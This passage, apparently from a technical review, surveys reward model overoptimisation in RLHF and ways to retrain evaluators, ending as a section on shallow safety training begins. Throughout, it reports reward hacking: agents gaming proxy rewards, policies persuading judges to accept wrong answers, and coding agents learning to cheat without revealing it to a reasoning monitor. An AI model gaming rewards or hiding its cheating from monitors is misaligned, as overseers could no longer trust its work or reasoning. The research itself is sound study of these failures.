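The problem showed up first in games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on a reward predictor fitted to comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. They normally kept collecting comparisons as the agent learned, but when they collected them all at the beginning, performance was poor. The agent later reached situations that the early clips did not cover, so the predictor had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies.

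The labels in this test came from the tasks' true rewards, so human error cannot explain the failure. The test is an extreme case, though, because its first clips showed untrained agents, whereas a language model is already fairly competent when its reward model's data are collected.

Measuring the effect in language models requires true scores for a very large number of answers, which are expensive to get from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

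They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n, which trains nothing and simply keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as KL grew, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

- d(a − b × d) for best-of-n
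- d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. (The worked example follows the first formula exactly, with a = 0.71 and b = 0.125.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction.

The second formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at a KL of about 20, and lowering b to 0.35 moves it to about 41. A modestly more robust reward model can therefore let the policy move much further before quality falls.

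Larger proxies had lower values of b. Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, since proxies trained on fewer were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Two other results were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy any sooner. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, since it limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this second result may depend heavily on the training settings.

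### What later work has changed

The same curve appears in methods with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. These methods still learn from a fixed set of comparisons, which may matter more than whether they use a frozen reward model.

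How much the number of comparisons matters was unclear in Gao and colleagues' results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which every answer's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve. A comparison then carries no information about any answer outside it. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and no policy can expect to do better than always picking the best of those. If s is the standard deviation of quality, K the KL budget and p the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

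s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit. The logarithm grows slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the logarithm from 7.1 to 13.3, which increases the largest possible gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range of data, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the square root in particular.

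They selected or reweighted answers from the starting policy and did not train any policies, so a developer cannot take a safe KL for reinforcement learning directly from the formula. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimise.

A frozen reward model does not always fall behind the policy during a run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on rewards from a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and checked the rewards against an answer key for all 25,600 samples. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign that the policy had found answers the judge overrated. This result shows that a policy can change without making its reward model fail, although the run was short and a judge of correctness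 has a clearer standard to apply than a judge of helpfulness or harm.

### Why more of the old data does not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimisation as *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change between training and use but the right output for each input stays the same. In RLHF, the policy comes to write different answers from those the reward model was trained on, though judges would still make the same choice between any two given answers.

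Covariate shift does little harm if some setting of the model's parameters matches the judges on every answer and there is enough data to find it. It causes trouble when the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting matches the judges exactly, because the best setting is then a compromise that depends on which answers the data contain.

Let θ° be the reward model parameters with the lowest expected loss on the starting policy's answers, and θ* those with the lowest expected loss on the current policy's answers. On the current policy's answers, the expected loss of θ° is never lower than that of θ*, and in general the two are equal only before the first policy update. Collecting more comparisons from the starting policy brings the fitted reward model closer to θ° rather than θ*. Even with unlimited data of that kind and unlimited training, the policy may never reach the best policy.

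In the worked example, θ° is the line with a slope of 2. For answers with a mean length of m hundred words, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 4 − 2m, so the slope is 1 at 150 words, 0 at 200 and −2 at 300. A straight line is enough to guide the policy to the best length, as long as someone keeps refitting it to the answers the policy currently produces.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

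Refitting would normally require new comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones and give more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. For a pair of answers A and B, the *importance weight* is

w = (π(A)/π₁(A)) × (π(B)/π₁(B)),

the current policy's probability for each answer divided by the starting policy's. Multiplying each pair's loss by w makes the expected loss on the old data equal to the loss on the current policy's answers. The judges' preferences drop out of the ratio because they are the same for both policies. The method does need the starting policy's probabilities, which rules out comparisons of unknown origin.

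Suppose the policy in the worked example has moved to a mean of 150 words. A 150-word answer is now 7.4 times as likely as before, and a 125-word answer is exactly as likely, so a pair made up of these two answers has a weight of 7.4. A pair of 50-word and 100-word answers has a weight of about 0.0003, so the first pair counts about 22,000 times as much as the second.

The method is meant to do this, but as a result a small number of pairs determine the fit. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 90,000 comparisons in this example carry about as much information as 30 equally weighted ones, even though the policy has moved only 2 units of KL. At a KL of 8, the old data would be practically useless.

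The paper's error bound has the same weakness. If no weight exceeds W, the bound on the reward model's extra loss grows in proportion to W, and part of it shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. If W is ten times larger, keeping that part the same takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore *flatten* the weights by raising them to a small power, 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. This reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. A power of 0.001 would shrink the 22,000-fold difference above to about 1%. Weights for real text vary much more, because each is a product of ratios, one for every token, but even two pairs whose weights differ by a factor of e^100 end up within about 11% of each other.

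Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too many resources, so one team retrained it after every 100,000 generated answers. Each time, they also made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty and reset the critic. Retraining more often gave worse results, possibly because the critic had to start learning again each time.

The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's answers to the reference answers in the dataset. Two stages include one correction and three stages include two.

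| Model and task | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries but small for chat. The method needed no new labels and added about 19% to training time in a timed run with Pythia 1B. It also did well when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, scoring 70.4% after three stages, compared with 57.0% for standard training.

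It is less clear whether the importance weights produced these gains. In a test with one random seed, standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Keeping the original reward model and moving only the KL reference raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Together, the weights and the refitted reward model added about one to four points, while the standard deviation across seeds was two to three points.

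In that run, the policy got much better when it could move further under the same reward model. It should have got worse if the stale reward model had been the main obstacle, so the KL penalty was probably keeping the policy from learning more from a reward model that was still useful. A weaker penalty explains only part of the improvement, because tuning β for standard PPO helped but did not match the full method.

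A small demonstration in the same paper supports the theory more cleanly. The action is a point on a plane, the reward model is a network with four hidden units, and the reweighting uses unflattened weights. As the policy moved, the reward model became less accurate on the policy's current actions, and the true reward rose and then declined. With reweighting every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible one in three stages. Unflattened weights are workable in two dimensions, but text has far too many dimensions for them.

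### Signs that a reward model is out of date

The easiest way to detect that a reward model is falling behind the policy requires no new labels. In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled two answers from the policy to each of 1,000 prompts and recorded the difference in reward between them. The variance of these differences shrank as reinforcement learning went on, which means the reward model was giving increasingly similar scores to different answers to the same prompt.

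This sign can mislead in both directions. The differences between the reward model's scores also shrink when the policy's answers become more alike, which is common in reinforcement learning and need not involve any fault in the reward model. In the worked example, the differences would not shrink, because the straight line still separates a 300-word answer from a 400-word one just as sharply, but in the wrong order. Dou and colleagues' remedy may fail for the same reason. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons in a way that widens its score differences on new answers, but no label confirms that the wider differences favor the better answers.

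When the differences between rewards in a group shrink, GRPO can make the problem worse because it divides by their standard deviation, which enlarges the remaining differences even if they are mostly noise.

Another sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately. If the models were all fitted to the same comparisons but score a new answer very differently, the data probably did not determine how good that kind of answer is. Developers can also lower the reward for answers on which the models disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three existing rules for combining the scores, which use the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three models give a familiar answer 5, 5 and 5, and an unusual one 9, 6 and 3. The average favours the unusual answer, 6 to 5, but the lowest score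 favours the familiar one, 5 to 3, as does the average minus half the variance.

Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they do not share. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) split each model's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. With four models, the error variance of the average score is Var(c) + Var(u)/4, while the expected disagreement is ¾ × Var(u).

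| Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

The second ensemble disagrees a tenth as much as the first but has about three times the error variance. Afrin and Shihab prove that the error that the models share cannot be identified from the scores alone, because adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

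Stale reward models may well share their errors, since they extrapolate from the same old data. In the worked example, every straight line in an ensemble would score 400 words above 250. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in practice in *Helping or Herding?*. Ensembles reduced overoptimisation, and did so better when their members came from separate pretraining runs, but some kinds of exploitation survived because all the members made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a matching theoretical result, in which a growing ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that is best under the biased average.

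Eisenstein and colleagues also found that optimising a policy against one reward model did not raise its score from another trained on the same data. A second reward model that isn't used to train the policy is therefore a useful monitor. If the training score climbs and the second score stays flat, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the first model.

The most direct check is accuracy on fresh samples. Developers draw pairs of answers from the current policy, ask judges to compare them, and count how often the reward model agrees. They need a baseline for comparison, because reward models make many mistakes even on familiar text. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reported 72.3% accuracy on prompts and answers like those in the training data, so 70% on fresh samples would be no cause for alarm. The estimate is also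 noisy, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points for 500 fresh pairs.

Accuracy can also fall simply because the answers are harder to compare. As a policy improves, its answers may become closer in quality and harder for anyone to rank. Having two judges label some of the same pairs helps detect this, because if they agree less than before, the comparisons have become harder.

### Errors that were there from the start

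Some gaps between score and true quality are not caused by lag. Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds, using names from a classification of the ways optimising a measure can spoil it. *Regressional* error is noise in the score. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting high scores selects partly for quality and partly for noise. When the two have equal variance, a 4-point rise in the score brings a 2-point rise in quality. The score overstates the gain in quality from the first step, but quality never falls.

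*Extremal* error appears when the policy leaves the range of the training data, as in the worked example. Because their gold scores fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that simple noise was not the only cause, and they expect extremal error to be mainly responsible. They link regressional error to the constant a and extremal error to b. In their simplified analysis of RLHF with periodic fresh feedback, retraining reduces the damage from b but does not change the effect of a.

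Biased judges are a separate problem, because people sometimes choose answers that only look right. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not. A reward model fitted to such choices has the wrong target before the policy changes, and new comparisons from the same judges will repeat the mistake. Gao and colleagues' experiments cannot measure this, because their gold model is correct by definition.

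Comparing accuracy on old and current answers helps to tell the causes apart:

| Cause | Agreement with judges on held-out old answers | Agreement with judges on current answers | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staleness | High | Low | Comparisons of current answers |
| Too few comparisons | Low | Low | More comparisons, preferably of current answers |
| Biased judges | Can be high | Can be high | Better judges, or an independent check |

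The bias in the last row is the dangerous one because a reward model that has it can pass every test that uses the original judges. Detecting it requires an outside standard, such as an answer key or more careful experts. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a single imperfect standard cannot be distinguished from an error shared by every reward model in the ensemble. Two standards with independent errors make it possible to distinguish them, and ideally the two work in different ways, such as an automatic checker and a separate judge.

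The remedy for a stale reward model is to train it on new comparisons of the answers the policy now writes. This creates a complication, because the policy then generates the data that its own reward model learns from. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this as a game between the two models.

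## Retraining the reward model while the policy changes

Developers usually keep a reward model up to date through *iterated RLHF*, which repeats the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training the policy.

### The loop and its three choices

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the loop as an algorithm. One round goes like this:

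1. The latest policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. Judges pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds.
4. They train a new reward model on the combined data, always starting from the same base model.
5. They combine the new reward model with those from earlier rounds.
6. They choose the parameters from which the policy will start.
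7. They train the policy on the combined reward.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 each leave a choice:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round only; all rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward models | The latest only; the average or the lowest of all their scores; one model with averaged parameters |
| Policy's starting point | The previous policy; the original fine-tuned model; a point in between |

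Retraining the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far takes more compute each round. With 1,000 new comparisons per round, four rounds of training process 10,000 comparisons, compared with 4,000 if each round used only the new ones, not counting repeated passes over the data.

The in-between starting point lies a fraction η of the way from the previous round's starting parameters to its final ones. If every round moves the policy one unit in the same direction and η = 0.5, the fourth round starts 1.5 units from the original model. It would start 3 units away if each round continued from where the previous one ended, and 0 units away if each round restarted from the original model.

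Wolf and colleagues credit Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic with the first use of iterated RLHF, in 2022. The team updated its reward models and policies about weekly with new human comparisons, partly because the reward models had too little data on high-scoring answers. It restarted the policy from the original model each time. Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2, released in 2023, and used them to train successive versions of the chat model.

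### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues tested the options on a small scale, with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

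The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001. Even at a KL divergence of 200, it subtracted only 0.02 from the reward, so it did little to stop the policy from overoptimising. In the first round, the policy overoptimised, and its true score (from the simulated judge) fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200.

By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at high KL, whichever comparisons the reward model was trained on. Training it on all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. Training it on a fixed-size sample worked slightly better than using only the latest round. Having the sample cover every prompt once helped only a little, mostly at KL values between 100 and 250.

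A reward model trained on only the latest round uses 1,000 comparisons, as many as the first-round model. Its advantage over that model must therefore come mainly from *which* answers the judge compared, though this setting had only four runs. The further gain from keeping the comparisons from every round may come largely from having more data, since 1,000 comparisons is below the minimum of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed.

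Combining reward models made little difference at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, averaging their scores or taking the lowest helped much more, and by the fourth round both methods nearly matched the results of pooling all the comparisons.

Results depended heavily on where the policy started each round, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's answers had become less varied, so reinforcement learning had few alternatives to select from. Starting from a point between the original model and the previous policy gave steady improvement on average, but did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most.

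Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, got good results from continuing with the current policy and moving the KL reference along with it. This probably worked because their policy had suffered less damage. It was still improving under its old reward model when they refitted that model, whereas Wolf and colleagues' policy had often gone far past its best point. A better reward model can stop further damage but can't easily restore variety that the policy has already lost.

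Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of the reward model's and the judge's scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. The distributions diverged at high KL in every round, though fastest in the first. Average scores can hide this kind of error, which matters because training pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring answers.

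### Why old comparisons steady the loop

The previous section's example of answer length shows another reason to keep old data. True quality there peaks at 200 words, and a straight-line reward model fitted to answers averaging m hundred words has a slope of 4 − 2m. Suppose every round restarts the policy at a mean of 100 words and trains it fully under a KL penalty of weight β. Its new mean is then

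1 + 0.0625 × slope/β.

If the reward model uses comparisons from every round, its slope depends on the mean length averaged over all rounds. The table gives the policy's mean length, in words, at the end of each round.

| Comparisons used | β | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | 0.25 | 150 | 125 | 138 | 131 |
| Latest round | 0.125 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
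| All rounds | 0.25 | 150 | 138 | 135 | 135 |
| All rounds | 0.125 | 200 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

With β = 0.125 and a reward model trained only on the latest comparisons, the policy keeps alternating between answers averaging 100 and 200 words. Comparisons of answers around 100 words produce a reward model that favours length, so the policy moves to 200 words. Around 200 words, length makes no difference on average, so the next reward model is flat and the policy, restarted at 100 words, stays there. This happens even though each reward model is the best straight-line fit to its own data. With a smaller β, the swings would grow.

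Keeping the old comparisons prevents this, because each new round then changes only part of the data. The policy settles at a mean length of 150 words, the same length it would reach if trained on true quality with that KL penalty.

Wolf and colleagues connect the loop to the theory of *performative prediction*, which studies models whose predictions change the data they later receive. A reward model is stable if training a policy on it, and then refitting it to that policy's answers, produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining provably converges to a stable reward model if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. PPO generally violates the last condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy. A larger β helps by making the policy less sensitive to changes in the reward model.

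The swings in this example are an extreme case. Wolf and colleagues' restarted policies improved over the rounds even with only the latest comparisons, probably because a neural network, unlike a straight line, can represent a curve.

### Updating after every batch

Instead of waiting for a round to finish, developers can update the reward model continuously. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A larger reward model, trained on real human choices, simulated the judges. Each cycle had four steps:

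1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the judge compares two of the 16 for each prompt.
2. The reward model updates on those 64 choices.
3. The policy updates on the same prompts, using the new reward model.
4. The policy updates again on 64 fresh prompts, with scores from the reward model and no new labels.

Because the reward model updates first, it has already learned from the current policy's answers when the policy trains on its scores.

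For each answer in a pair, the policy's training signal is p − ½, where p is the reward model's predicted probability that a judge would prefer that answer. If p is 0.6 for one answer, that answer gets +0.1 and the other gets −0.1. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods of this general kind improve for some number of batches and then collapse. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate avoids the collapse but gives worse results.

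To solve this, they add a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With ε = 0.02, for example, signals of +0.10 and −0.10 become +0.12 and −0.08. If the reward model rates an answer just below its rival, at p = 0.49, its signal goes from −0.01 to +0.01, so training now slightly encourages that answer.

Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but do not establish why. A plausible cause of the collapse is that an answer's probability can rise only to 1 but can keep falling tenfold indefinitely. The lost probability goes to other answers, including bad ones that nobody has compared. The nudge makes downward pushes weaker than upward ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding a constant has no average effect on answers drawn at random from the current policy, as with critics that misjudge only the starting state. The effect may depend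 on the method's selection of pairs for their highest and lowest scores.

The method also replaces the fixed KL reference with a moving average of the policy's past parameters. This average trails the policy, like a follower in the first section's lag model, so the KL penalty limits how fast the policy moves more than how far it eventually goes. This makes sense only if the reward model keeps up with the policy.

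The best version, trained on fewer than 20,000 comparisons, matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Continuous updating explains only part of this tenfold reduction. That version also has 100 small add-on networks that predict the judge's choice, and it selects comparisons where their predictions vary most. The judge's choice will be informative if half the networks give an answer a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, but probably not if they all give it 90%.

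Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with ordinary RLHF. This thousandfold projection extends the ordinary method's curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they used, so it is much less certain than the tenfold result. The simulated judge supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the experiment couldn't detect answers that scored well only because the judge was wrong.

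In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write critiques of pairs of answers and used a second model to score the critiques. The scoring model became steadily less accurate during reinforcement learning when they froze it, but stayed accurate when they updated it before every policy step.

In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward model that judges individual steps. In a text-based household game, updating the reward model along with the policy raised success from 51.1% to 55.6% on familiar kinds of task and from 59.3% to 61.8% on unfamiliar ones. The gains on computer-use tasks were much smaller, from 48.3% to 49.6% and from 19.8% to 20.0%.

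### Scoring rules that change with the policy

For tasks such as creative writing, developers often replace the numerical reward model with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a language model uses to score answers. A fixed rubric can also go out of date, because the policy may learn to satisfy the wording without doing the task, or nearly every answer may eventually get the same high score.

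In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a language model redesign the scoring system during training. Every five training steps, this designer model reviews recent answers and their scores, looks for a fault and proposes several repairs. The program then rescores those answers under the current system and each proposal. It adopts a proposal only if it corrects the faulty scores, leaves sound ones alone and still separates better answers from worse ones.

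The designer can change how the system combines scores as well as the criteria. Suppose an essay with invented statistics scores 9 on each of three style criteria and 2 on accuracy. Its average is 7.25, which beats an honest essay that scores 7 on everything. The accuracy score reflects the invented statistics, but averaging dilutes its effect. If the system instead took the style average and subtracted 3 points for any invented fact, the essay would score 6 and lose to the honest one.

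Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on writing and on role-play. Three AI judges not used in training scored the results, and a separate audit counted known forms of reward hacking, meaning tricks that earn a high score without the intended behaviour.

| Scoring system | Writing score | Hacking in writing | Role-play score | Hacking in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before reinforcement learning) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
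| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| One fixed rubric per prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

In writing, EvoRS beat the better fixed rubric by only half a point, but it cut reward hacking by more than half. In role-play, fixed rubrics made the model slightly worse, while EvoRS improved it by almost 5 points.

Li and colleagues also used EvoRS's final scoring system from the start of a new run. That run scored 56.3 on writing and 60.6 on role-play, hardly better than the simple fixed rubrics. The benefit of EvoRS seems to depend on having the right scoring system at each stage of the policy's training, because if EvoRS had helped only by finding a better scoring system, using the final version throughout should have worked at least as well.

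Developers can also delay updates until the scores stop being useful. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RACE, in which one 8-billion-parameter model alternates between answering prompts and writing rubrics. A smaller frozen model uses the rubrics to score the answers. Training uses GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of answers with identical scores. When the model switched between the two jobs on a fixed schedule, 27% to 32% of groups had identical scores for the first 800 steps, and 44% did by step 1,000.

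Identical scores can mean that the answers are alike or that the rubric misses real differences between them. RACE checks how much the answers vary in wording and meaning. It skips groups whose answers are alike and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from the other groups as training examples for rubric writing. Training switches from the policy to rubric writing once enough groups have high, nearly equal scores, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving. The stretches of policy training got shorter as the policy improved, from an average of 27.0 steps in the first half of the run to 21.4 in the second.

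RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.0 and 71.1 for two methods that keep their rubrics fixed during policy training. An existing method that alternates every 50 steps scored 71.3. When Chen and colleagues kept the rest of RACE but switched at random or fixed times, the average fell to 71.4 and 71.3 respectively, which suggests that most of RACE's gain on these tasks came from when it updated the evaluator.

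RACE's rubric training can reinforce the old rubric's mistakes, because it uses no outside label to determine which answer is better. If the old rubric scored two answers 0.90 and 0.89, RACE rewards a new rubric for separating them more widely in the same order, and gives full marks for a gap of 0.05. If the old order was wrong, a rubric that corrects it loses marks. Still, the old order seems to be right often enough to help, since RACE's rubrics scored 49.2 on RewardBench 2, a test of whether evaluators recognise good answers, against 46.0 for the existing fixed-schedule method.

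### When the evaluator and the policy adapt too closely

A reward model that adapts quickly can lose what it learned earlier. *FLoRA* (2025), a study of robots that learn from human preferences, fine-tuned a reward model on a small set of new preferences about how a robot should close a drawer. The updated model gave high reward only in a narrow range of situations, and a policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer.

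A good policy can also cause forgetting, because it produces few examples of failure. If it fails 1% of the time, a fresh sample of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no failures. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studies robot and driving policies that train on their own output. In three generations of one run, updating a success detector on data without failures left it unable to detect the next policy's failures. This was unusual. Elsewhere, using a frozen detector instead would have changed only 7 of 114 decisions about whether to keep a new policy, and none of the final policies. Storing old failures is still an easy precaution.

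A fast-changing reward also adds lag in the critic, whose predictions go out of date each time the reward model changes. Asghari and colleagues' method has no critic, so it avoids this lag.

The most serious danger is that the evaluator and the policy come to agree on something false. Majority voting is an extreme case, because it treats the policy's most common answer as correct. If the policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, the vote usually rewards the wrong answer, and training makes it more common. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves, in a theoretical model, that this feedback can lead the policy to give the same answer to every question.

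Adding AI judges doesn't necessarily help. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a policy on the lowest score from three judges, so that an answer had to satisfy all of them. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while its accuracy stayed the same. A fourth judge, not used in training, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. The policy had learned to persuade this kind of judge in general. When a judge had to commit to its own answer before grading, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong ones, which suggests that the judges had lacked independence from the answers they were grading.

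Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey this problem and conclude that such loops need either outside preference data or an evaluator trained to resist exploitation by the policy. They cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the written reasoning of coding agents and, at first, detected cheating well. Once the monitor became part of the training signal, agents could learn to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

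Checked outcomes are one source of outside information. In *RLAnything*, a step's reward is the outcome of the whole task (+1 or −1) plus the average of the reward model's three judgements of that step (also +1 or −1 each). If all three judgements oppose the outcome, the reward is zero; otherwise it has the same sign as the outcome. The reward model then learns to favour judgements that agree with this combined reward. Because it learns by comparing the three judgements with each other, a step provides no correction if all three make the same mistake about it.

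### How often to retrain

More frequent retraining doesn't have to mean more labels, because developers can spread the same number over more updates. What grows is the computation, if they train a new reward model on all the data each time. With N labels in total and K equally spaced retrainings, the reward models process

N(K + 1)/2

comparisons. For 200,000 labels and 8 retrainings, that is 900,000. Retraining after every batch of 64 would require more than 300 million. Asghari and colleagues avoid this by updating the existing model, which processes each comparison about once but gives up the fresh start that protects against forgetting.

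Noise sets another limit, through the same trade-off with lag that governs the choice of step size. Suppose labels arrive at a rate of ρ per policy step and each retraining uses only those collected since the last one. Retraining every T steps then provides ρT labels. If s² is the noise variance of one label and v is the policy's speed, the squared error just before the next retraining is roughly

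s²/(ρT) + (vT)².

The first term is the noise and the second is the lag. The best interval is

T = (s²/(2ρv²))^(1/3).

With s = 1, ρ = 1 and v = 0.01, the best interval is about 17 steps, and the error is 0.09. Retraining every 4 steps raises the error to 0.25, and retraining every 68 steps raises it to 0.48. If the policy moves eight times as fast, the reward model needs retraining four times as often, but doubling the supply of labels shortens the best interval by only about a fifth. Keeping old comparisons reduces the noise, which allows more frequent retraining as long as the old data still apply.

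The methods in this section differ as much in where their outside information comes from as in how often they update:

| Method | When the evaluator changes | New information from outside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | After every 6,000 policy steps | 1,000 comparisons from a simulated judge |
| Asghari and colleagues | After every 64 comparisons | 64 choices by a simulated judge |
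| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Before every policy step | Existing human critiques |
| *RLAnything* | At every training step | Checked task outcomes |
| EvoRS | Every five steps, if a proposed repair passes | None beyond the AI designer and scorer |
| RACE | When scores become high and nearly equal | None beyond the frozen judge |

Human labels are expensive, so it helps to use them for more than one policy. A comparison applies only to the two answers that the judge saw. The human critiques in Wang, Wang and colleagues' experiment stay useful for longer, because each one explains what is wrong with a fixed pair of answers, and a program can check any number of new critiques of that pair against it. Training therefore needed no new human labels. With some of the work running in parallel, each training step took 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter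 model.

Some labels are also worth keeping out of the loop. *Keep or Roll Back?* found that even an error-free judge would have kept worse policies, because improvements on the loop's own data did not carry over to new data. Only a sealed test set, which neither the policy nor the evaluator had trained on, revealed this.

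## Whether safety training is shallower than capability training

An up-to-date reward model gives the policy a better training signal but doesn't determine how deeply the policy changes. Researchers often call the effect of safety training on language models shallow, which can mean at least three things: it changes few output tokens, only a small part of the network carries the new behaviour, or later training easily reverses it. A behaviour can be shallow in one of these senses but not in another.

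Nearly all the evidence comes from open models, often with 7 to 9 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the weights. The largest commercial models may differ.

### How far into an answer the change reaches

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two chat models, based on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base models. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and gave both versions of each model the request and the first part of the answer. At every position, they measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

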